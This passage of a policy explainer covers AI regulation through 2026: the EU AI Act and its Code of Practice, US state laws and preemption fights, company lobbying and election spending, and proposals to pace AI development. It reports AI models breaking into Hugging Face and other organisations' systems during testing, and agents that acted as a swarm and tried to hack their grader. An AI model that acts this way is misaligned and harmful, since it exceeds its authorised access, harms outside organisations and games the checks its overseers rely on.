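It is too early to judge how well the laws work. California's has applied since January 2026, but incident reports to the state are confidential, and the first anonymised summaries are not due until January 2027. New York could not punish anyone under its act in 2026 and spent the autumn preparing. It opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the act, EconoTimes'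 *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. Large developers must register by 1 January 2027 or risk fines of $1,000 a day, which is about one minute's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

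## How did the appeals shape the European Union's AI Act?

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal did not mention general-purpose models. When the Act became law in August 2024, it required developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The pause letter contributed to this change, though probably less than ChatGPT did. Some of the researchers who had called for such rules later helped write the detailed procedures.

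### From risky uses to general-purpose models

The Commission's draft sorted AI systems by purpose. It banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and set strict rules for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. A model that can do thousands of things fits this scheme badly. A small firm that built a hiring tool on a large company's model would have been responsible for faults in a model it could not inspect.

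The draft then went to the elected European Parliament and the Council, where national governments negotiate, and both had to agree on it. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the Council's talks, proposed excluding general-purpose systems unless they were used for a high-risk purpose. The Future of Life Institute and other campaign groups wanted the Act to cover them. France restored them to the draft after taking over the chair in 2022. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. General-purpose systems that might be used for a high-risk purpose would have to meet some of the high-risk rules, and the Commission would work out the details later.

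Governments had negotiated that text for months, so ChatGPT can hardly have influenced it. Europe's plans to regulate general-purpose AI predate both ChatGPT and the pause letter.

### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on Commission documents that Time obtained through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and expressed concern that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. A Commission source complained that they "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

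OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper in September, arguing that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was not high-risk in itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. Microsoft and Google had already argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that chose a risky use. The table compares OpenAI's main requests with the position Parliament adopted in June 2023 and with the final law.

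| OpenAI's request | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | Agreed, with a separate and shorter list of duties | Agreed, with separate duties that are stricter for the most capable models |
| Drop an amendment making a system high-risk if its output could pass for human work | Dropped | Labelling rules instead |
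| Exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting exam questions | Exemption for systems with no material effect on decisions | Exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks |

OpenAI also wanted developers to be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons, without waiting for a long official assessment.

Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for." That fairly describes the June text, but it does not prove that OpenAI's paper was the cause. Larger companies had made the same case, and lawmakers had their own reasons to reject the amendment on human-like output, which would have put almost any chatbot in the same category as software that screens job applicants. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, made the better complaint that OpenAI described its safety measures at length but objected when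 lawmakers proposed to make such measures a legal minimum.

In May 2023, the same month he asked the US Senate to require licences for AI, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the threat.

### Parliament answers the pause letter

On 17 April 2023, less than four weeks after the pause letter, twelve members of Parliament published a reply, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They came from five political groups, from the Greens to the conservatives, and included Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, who led Parliament's work on the Act. They wrote that the Act covered specific high-risk uses and that powerful general-purpose systems needed additional rules. They promised to write rules "specifically tailored to foundation models", which are large models that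 developers can adapt to many tasks.

The twelve members accepted the pause letter's "core message", which they took to be that AI needed much more political attention. They disagreed with its "more alarmist statements" and did not endorse a six-month halt. They also asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and President Biden to convene a world summit on AI. Britain held one that November.

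Their reply is unusually direct evidence that an open letter reached the people writing a law. But Benifei and Tudorache had circulated draft duties for general-purpose AI in mid-March, a week before the pause letter appeared, so the letter probably gave them public support for something they already wanted to do.

European lawmakers had also heard from other researchers. SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) reported that a group of prominent AI experts had just asked the EU to widen the Act. One of them, Timnit Gebru, was a critic of the pause letter but agreed with its organisers that the law should cover the companies that build general-purpose models.

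Parliament adopted its position on 14 June. It would require developers of foundation models to assess and reduce foreseeable risks, prevent illegal output and disclose their use of copyrighted training material. Two weeks later, more than 150 executives, including the heads of Renault and Siemens, asked lawmakers to scale back these requirements. LeCun also signed, according to Shin's (2023) *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a 'critical productivity gap'*.

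### France, Germany and Italy propose self-regulation

That autumn, negotiators discussed a compromise with stricter duties for the most powerful models. It nearly collapsed at a meeting on 9 November 2023, when several governments objected to any rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives ended the meeting two hours early, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023).

France, Germany and Italy circulated their alternative nine days later. They wanted what they called "mandatory self-regulation", a code of conduct under which developers would publish technical information about their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that a company would face sanctions only after repeated breaches. The three governments argued, as IBM had to the US Senate, that the risk lies in how people apply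 AI and not in the technology. Fortune (2023) pointed out that their plan could have covered ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model behind it.

Two start-ups strongly influenced this position. Germany's government championed Aleph Alpha, whose investors included SAP and Bosch. Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral and France's digital minister until 2022, led Mistral's lobbying in France. Both companies feared that heavy regulation would stop them from catching up with American rivals.

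Paperwork costs a start-up proportionally more than it costs Google, and the compromise under discussion already addressed this because its strictest duties would have fallen on the largest models, which were American. Self-regulation would also have hurt other small European firms, which would again have been responsible for models they had not built.

AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November to warn of "a weakened or failed AI Act" if the law left out foundation models. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, raised the same concern and described the three countries' plan as lofty principles with no outside check. It is hard to know whether the letter influenced the German government, because Parliament had already refused to give up binding rules and the governments needed its agreement.

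After three days of talks, the negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. Parliament secured binding duties for all general-purpose models, but the governments kept those duties light for most models, won further exemptions for open ones, and left the details to a code of practice. Less than three months later, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which irritated members of Parliament who had heard Mistral described as Europe's independent alternative.

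### What the systemic-risk tier requires

Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities or reach could cause harm on a large scale across the EU. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, though a developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add smaller models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold and must also:

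- test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including any that arise during development
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware that holds it against attackers

The AI Act requires more than transparency but does not go as far as licensing, although the Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a dangerous model. Marcus, Amodei and Russell all asked the US Senate to create a recall power in 2023.

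### A code written partly by the campaigners

The Act's duties are broad, and the Code of Practice clarifies details such as what counts as an adequate test. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and nearly 1,000 companies, researchers and campaign groups took part. Bengio was one of the chairs responsible for the chapter on safety and security, and Markus Anderljung, lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, was a vice-chair. Both had published their proposals a year earlier.

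Companies also had influence. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, complained that model developers attended separate workshops with the drafters.

The Code appeared on 10 July 2025. Under the safety chapter, a developer first writes a framework that states how it will measure risks and which levels it will not accept. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, it works out how the model could contribute to harm, tests the model and compares the result with the limits in its framework. If the risk is too high, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. It reports all this to the AI Office before release.

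Outside evaluators must normally test the model too, but a developer can skip this if the model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed, or if no qualified evaluators can be found. The developer must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within fifteen.

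The Code's main weakness is that each company still chooses its own limits, as under the Seoul commitments of 2024. Under the Code, however, the AI Office sees the company's reasoning and can challenge it.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies that don't sign to comply with the Code's chapters in another way. The Commission listed 26 signatories in August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed, less than two years after resisting binding rules. Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter.

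Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty, went far beyond the Act and would hold back European companies that build on frontier models. He was partly right about its scope, since the Act mentions outside testing only as an option while the Code normally requires it. But lawmakers had asked for a code because the Act was so general, and any useful code would have added to it. Meta must still obey the Act, and by not signing the Code it gave up the simplest way to show that it does.

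### Requests for delay, and the omnibus

A week before the Code appeared, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act's main duties for two years. They complained that the rules were unclear and overlapping. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that there would be no grace period and "no pause".

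In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several digital laws, including the AI Act, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. The final version postponed the rules for high-risk uses by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products by a year, to August 2028. According to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*, the final version also extended certain exemptions to somewhat larger companies, put the AI Office in charge of enforcing the rules on general-purpose AI, and banned tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

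The companies therefore got much of the delay they wanted, but not for general-purpose models. The rules on hiring software and credit scoring, which were in the Commission's first draft, do not apply yet, while the rules on frontier models, which negotiators added later, already do. People who worry more about present discrimination than future catastrophe have good reason to be disappointed.

### Enforcement since August 2026

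Duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself and order changes. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly sales, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with yearly sales of €30 billion could therefore be fined up to €900 million, while California's safety law allows at most $1 million per violation.

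The Commission is short of staff for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a new panel of 60 independent experts supports the unit, and people who work with AI companies can report violations through a confidential channel.

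Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act that its models had broken into Hugging Face in July. But according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Benifei complained that Europe had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Both accounts could be true if the notification came after the post.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. It asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports.

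The Commission's tone became harsher in September. Regnier told AI developers that it was "high time" to get their house in order and reminded them that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A week later, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a security test. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience called current safeguards "entirely inadequate" (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

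In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins, including whether any victims were in the EU. Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. By early December officials were preparing formal investigations of both companies that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

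Any case will probably depend on whether the Act applies to a model that escapes from a test. Lawyers dispute this, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI can argue that the exemption covers a closed test, especially of a prototype it never meant to release. The Commission can reply that developers must manage systemic risks arising from development, and that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Neither argument is clearly right, because OpenAI did not intend to test anything on Hugging Face.

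If the companies win this argument, Europe's rules will do little about models that developers keep for internal use, which worry many of their own employees most. If the Commission wins, it will be able to punish a developer for careless testing before a model is on sale.

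## Do AI companies' actions match their calls for regulation?

In 2023, OpenAI asked the US Senate to require licenses for powerful AI models, and less than two years later it asked the White House for protection from state laws. Anthropic has given $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI regulation, but in February 2026 it weakened its promise to pause if its safety measures fell behind. In the 2026 elections, OpenAI's president and Anthropic's chief executive gave money to opposing campaigns.

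### OpenAI's 2025 request to the White House

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited suggestions for a national AI plan. OpenAI's head of global affairs sent the company's proposals on 13 March (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI (2025) presented them as a defence of "freedom of intelligence", meaning people's freedom to use AI as it advances.

OpenAI complained about the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. It suggested relief from state rules for companies that voluntarily shared their models with the federal government, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025). Silicon UK's *OpenAI Argues Case For AI-Friendly US Rules* quotes the proposal as offering these companies "liability protections", including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI had already agreed in 2024 to give the government such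 access, so it would have given up little, and it could have escaped the kind of law that California and New York passed later in 2025.

OpenAI mainly argued that Chinese developers would benefit if American ones had to comply with burdensome state laws (Fortune, 2025). Google similarly asked for a federal policy to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development", according to TechTarget.

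In 2025, OpenAI asked for relief from state rules without any binding federal rule to replace them. Under its proposal, officials could have examined a model only if the developer agreed, and could not have stopped its release. The federal agency Altman had asked the Senate for could have refused or revoked a licence. OpenAI could consistently have opposed state regulation while supporting a federal regulator with those powers.

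### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the ban. Microsoft's vice chair had endorsed federal licences for advanced models less than two years earlier.

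Amodei opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in a New York Times essay in June 2025, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He thought AI was changing too quickly to fix policy for a decade, and warned that the ban would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. He wanted a federal transparency rule, which he thought could then replace state laws.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a five-year version with him, then abandoned it and proposed removing the ban. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, though Cruz and other supporters of the ban joined the majority only once they knew they had lost.

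Republican leaders tried again that autumn to get preemption through Congress by adding it to the annual defence bill, but failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump instead signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them.

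An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one relies on lawsuits and financial pressure. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every federal move towards preemption since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The White House also pressured individual legislators. In early 2026 it pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

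In June 2026 two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft that would stop states from regulating AI development for three years. In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). The audits would be more frequent than those in Illinois, the only state to require any.

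Even so, the draft had little support. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

By early December 2026 Congress had not overridden state AI laws. Democrats will control both houses from January, which makes another ban on state laws without federal rules unlikely, but any federal law will probably need Trump's signature. Amodei has meanwhile become more supportive of state regulation. In his second essay on pacing, he wanted federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could be stricter in most areas.

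### Lobbying and election money

Federal disclosures show that OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta, which lobbies on many other subjects, spent more than $24 million in 2024. The forms list the bills a company discussed but not the position it took on them.

Election spending is easier to interpret, because donors choose a side. Much of it goes through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a $100 million network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 (Fortune, 2025). It supports light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that would override state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's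 president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who together gave $25 million (Gage, *The AI Factions*, 2026). By April 2026, the network and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit that two former members of Congress had set up to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" went to opponents of regulation (WYSU, 2026). In July it gave another $20 million, which a spokesperson said "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate" (Reuters, *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*, 2026).

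That restriction matters less than it seems, because a gift that pays for other campaigning can free up money for candidates. Public First Action gave $3 million to a committee supporting Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

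The most expensive fight was over Bores's campaign for Congress, which drew $21.3 million of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on primaries (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). The table shows how some of the candidates fared. Most of the amounts are from Stan (2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

| Race | Connection to AI laws or AI money | Result |
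|---|---|---|
| New York, 12th House district (Democratic primary) | Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First about $15 million for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
| Utah Senate | Fiefia criticised AI super PACs and kept campaigning for AI rules | Fiefia won |
| California, 11th House district | Public First backed Scott Wiener, author of SB 1047 and SB 53 | Wiener won |
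| South Carolina, US Senate | Leading the Future spent $4.8 million for Republican Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Montana, 1st House district | Leading the Future spent about $590,000 for Republican Aaron Flint | Flint lost |

Bores's defeat is weak evidence about whether voters want AI regulation, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. Bores also had more AI money behind him than against him. Nationally, too, groups that favour regulation, including some unconnected to Anthropic, outspent their opponents by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, according to Gage. These totals cover only reported spending for and against federal candidates, so they leave out state races and much of the networks' other campaigning.

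In the general election, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered. It put most of its money into safe seats. The group was modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that Fairshake favors such seats because small sums spent on sure winners reward loyal politicians and improve its win rate.

The Democrats Public First backed won and most of the Republicans it backed lost, which suggests that party mattered more than AI-related spending. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night. In one poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, note that more people cited corruption or the cost of living. Many of those 56% may have been thinking about data centres, since communities voted against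 data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Those measures did not concern testing models or reporting incidents.

Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left and says it will return in 2028.

### Nvidia's letter on open models

On 24 July 2026, four days before AI company employees published their statement on pacing, Nvidia and other companies urged US policymakers in a letter not to ban open models, as SiliconANGLE reported. Many of the 235 signers had a commercial interest in keeping open models available. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Amazon rents out computing power. If only a few companies could offer powerful models, both would depend on a few large customers.

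OpenAI signed this letter and also endorsed the employees' statement. The two positions are compatible in the short term because the best open models are some months behind the leading ones, so governments could slow the leading companies without restricting older, weaker models. But open models would get closer to the leaders as a slowdown continued, so a long one would need limits on open models too. Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have disagreed about open models and China all year, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *Pacing 2.0* (2026).

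### Does regulation help the largest companies?

Critics often say that AI companies call for regulation in order to hurt their competitors. The argument has four steps:

1. Complying with a safety rule has fixed costs, such as lawyers, auditors and a testing team, which are similar for small and large companies.
2. A large company can spread these costs over much more revenue.
3. Regulation therefore weakens small competitors or keeps them out of the market, to the benefit of large companies.
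4. Large companies know this, and it is why they ask for regulation.

Earle quotes the former US diplomat James Andrew Lewis as saying, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering".

The first two steps are sound. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 25% of revenue for a start-up that takes in $20 million, but only 0.017% for a company that takes in $30 billion.

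The third step depends on whom a law covers. Most duties in California's SB 53 apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the start-up would pay almost nothing. A developer just above that threshold would pay 1% of its revenue, or $5 million a year, which is about sixty times the share its largest rival pays. The exemption therefore moves the disadvantage from start-ups to medium-sized challengers. But one training run can cost $100 million, so an extra $5 million a year probably won't decide who competes. Licences would harm competition more, because companies would have to wait for permission. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal therefore fits the capture argument better than any law a state has passed, even though he wanted to spare start-ups.

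The fourth step is hard to reconcile with how companies responded to actual bills. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so a company hoping to burden smaller rivals had little reason to fear it and some reason to like it. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, and OpenAI had already lobbied the EU to soften its AI Act.

Support for preemption is also hard to explain as an attempt to gain an advantage over smaller competitors. Fifty different state laws would be hardest on a small company without a legal department, but OpenAI and Google asked the federal government to override such laws. A critic could reply that small companies are exempt from the strictest state laws, so the large ones would bear the cost alone. That may well be why they object, but it would also mean that these laws do not favour large companies.

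According to Gage, Leading the Future's supporters believe that regulation entrenches incumbents, although one of the group's largest donors is the president of an incumbent.

Another kind of regulatory capture fits the record better. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how the industry influences American rules. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that served some goals at the expense of others. They described several channels of influence:

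| Channel | What it means | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies governments discuss | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and similar direct persuasion | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing research, for example by funding it | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what policymakers learn about AI | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Relying on policymakers' respect for the industry's experts | 7 |
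| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

These numbers show how many experts thought of a channel, not how much it changed any law, and 17 people are a small sample. But the study explains how a company can gain from calling for regulation even if it dislikes most actual rules. When an executive asks for rules early, legislators consult that executive about the details. OpenAI called for licences, opposed SB 1047, offered voluntary access in place of state rules, and then endorsed milder state laws as the basis for a national one. No single step proves bad faith, and Altman may have changed his mind about what AI needs. Still, at each stage the company preferred a rule that bound it less than the one under discussion, which is the pattern the experts feared.

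Anthropic's record is more mixed. It asked California to soften SB 1047 and later supported SB 53, which mostly required what the company already did and so would have imposed higher costs on less careful rivals. But it also opposed the ban on state laws, and Amodei now wants an agency that could block his own company's training runs. A company interested only in hurting its competitors would be unlikely to ask for such an agency, unless it expected to pass the agency's tests more easily than they would. Legislators cannot rule that out, so they have good reason not to let Anthropic write the tests.

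### Weakened promises

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of promises about how it would handle increasingly dangerous models. It committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with one that separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to Time, the company would now consider delaying development only if it was leading the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

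Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped alone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic gives much the same reason for wanting regulation. But it also had competitors in 2023, when it made its promise to pause. A promise to pause that depends on what rivals do is much weaker, because the public most needs it when rivals are racing.

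OpenAI has weakened its promises as well. In July 2023 it pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling AI smarter than people, but Fortune reported in 2024 that the team responsible never received that much. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework allowing it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

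On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement's organisers cited the change made in February. The Next Web reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. The centre counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

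The signers included safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, so they probably disagreed about what Anthropic should do instead. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, became a safety adviser to Anthropic's competitor xAI in 2023. His role is a reason for caution about the choice of target, but it does not make the charge about the February policy less accurate.

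Anthropic still defends that policy with Kaplan's argument that pausing alone achieves little. Yet twelve days after the statement, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself, and said that Anthropic was already following a version with a 14-day delay. Anthropic accepted this short delay without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. Both companies can evidently pause briefly without a law requiring it, though each decides when to resume.

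In *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*, Carson (2026) asks whether outside evaluation of such powerful systems should depend on companies' promises. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's discretion, on its timetable and within limits it set. Amodei and Altman have since promised evaluators much wider access, but Carson wants binding standards and mandatory incident reports. Carson also speaks for Public First, whose affiliated nonprofit received $40 million from Anthropic.

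## What did the 2026 calls to slow AI development ask for, and what followed?

In January 2026 Dario Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI development untenable. By the end of November he was proposing a legal limit on the speed of AI development, and Anthropic had adopted a much weaker version of his proposal. OpenAI published its own proposal for limits the same day. President Trump preferred a voluntary accord, which six companies signed in September. Congress had not enacted either company's proposals by early December.

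### From disclosure to blocking releases

Amodei's January essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", warned that AI systems might turn on their makers, help murderers build biological weapons, entrench dictators or put much of the workforce out of a job. He asked governments for comparatively modest measures: transparency laws first, stricter rules later if the evidence supported them, and controls on selling advanced chips to China. He argued that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on.

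He asked for much more in June, in "Policy on the AI Exponential". Until then, Amodei explained, Anthropic had concentrated on transparency, chip controls and data about jobs because these "felt like all that was possible". He now wanted the government to treat frontier models like aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they carry passengers. Under his proposal:

- a qualified outside body would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three
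- the government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk
- developers would have to protect their models from theft
- developers would have to report safety incidents in the four areas promptly

The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. To prevent abuse, officials could block models only over the four listed dangers, and the law would include protections against political favouritism. The risk that a model might destroy jobs would not be grounds for blocking it. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that Anthropic offered separate policies for job losses, including wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job. Anthropic also asked Congress not to override state laws unless it passed a federal law at least as strong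 as this framework.

In June, Amodei thought that AI might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and so threaten humanity as a whole. That would call for harsher rules. He did not want to "get ahead of ourselves" by designing them yet, but he changed his mind within three months.

In July, Demis Hassabis published an essay proposing a standards body similar to Amodei's June plan. Both proposals would check models mainly at release, which can miss models that are never released. A break-in at Hugging Face that month showed this weakness, since one of the two OpenAI models involved was a prototype that the company never meant to sell.

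### Why Amodei changed his mind about slowing down

"We Must Pace the Frontier" came out on 12 September. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his view. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The other was the break-in.

Anthropic had published some evidence for the first reason. According to its *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's engineers now ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. This is a poor measure of progress, because a company can write more code without improving its models. METR produced a more useful estimate in November, after examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the findings.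 METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the difference. METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, though Anthropic redacted some of the report.

Researchers can write eight times as much code but make only twice as much progress, because they also have to choose good experiments and wait for chips to run them, and faster coding does little to help with either.

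Amodei was struck that the agents in the break-in worked as a devoted group, sacrificed themselves for its success and tried to hack the program grading them. He thought people could easily dismiss the episode because it did little damage, but he feared what a more capable swarm would do. He also refused to treat it as one company's failure. Anthropic itself had reported four cases of Claude models getting into outside systems without permission, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

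The two reasons are stronger together because, if AI were improving slowly, developers could study the break-in for several years before building a system that could do much more harm.

Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would first let evaluators work inside them, as bank supervisors sometimes do in banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models throughout, but take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it. The other steps depend on the evaluators, because rivals have little reason to trust a promise to slow down that nobody can check.

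Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Altman promised evaluators similar access at OpenAI on the same day. Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported slowing down. Musk's support was more surprising because his company had not joined the employees' statement on pacing in July.

### The five principles of November

On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for a law. "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" lists five principles, most of which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes at length:

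1. Risk assessment: a company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The assessment would cover the model's alignment, how well people can monitor it, and its security. The company would also publish any serious incidents that the model caused.
2. Testing and auditing: government agencies, or organisations that they license, would run compulsory tests as well.
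3. Embedded evaluators: every frontier company would have to give outsiders roughly an employee's access, so that they could judge whether its safety practices were adequate and whether it really followed them.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement: a company would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones.
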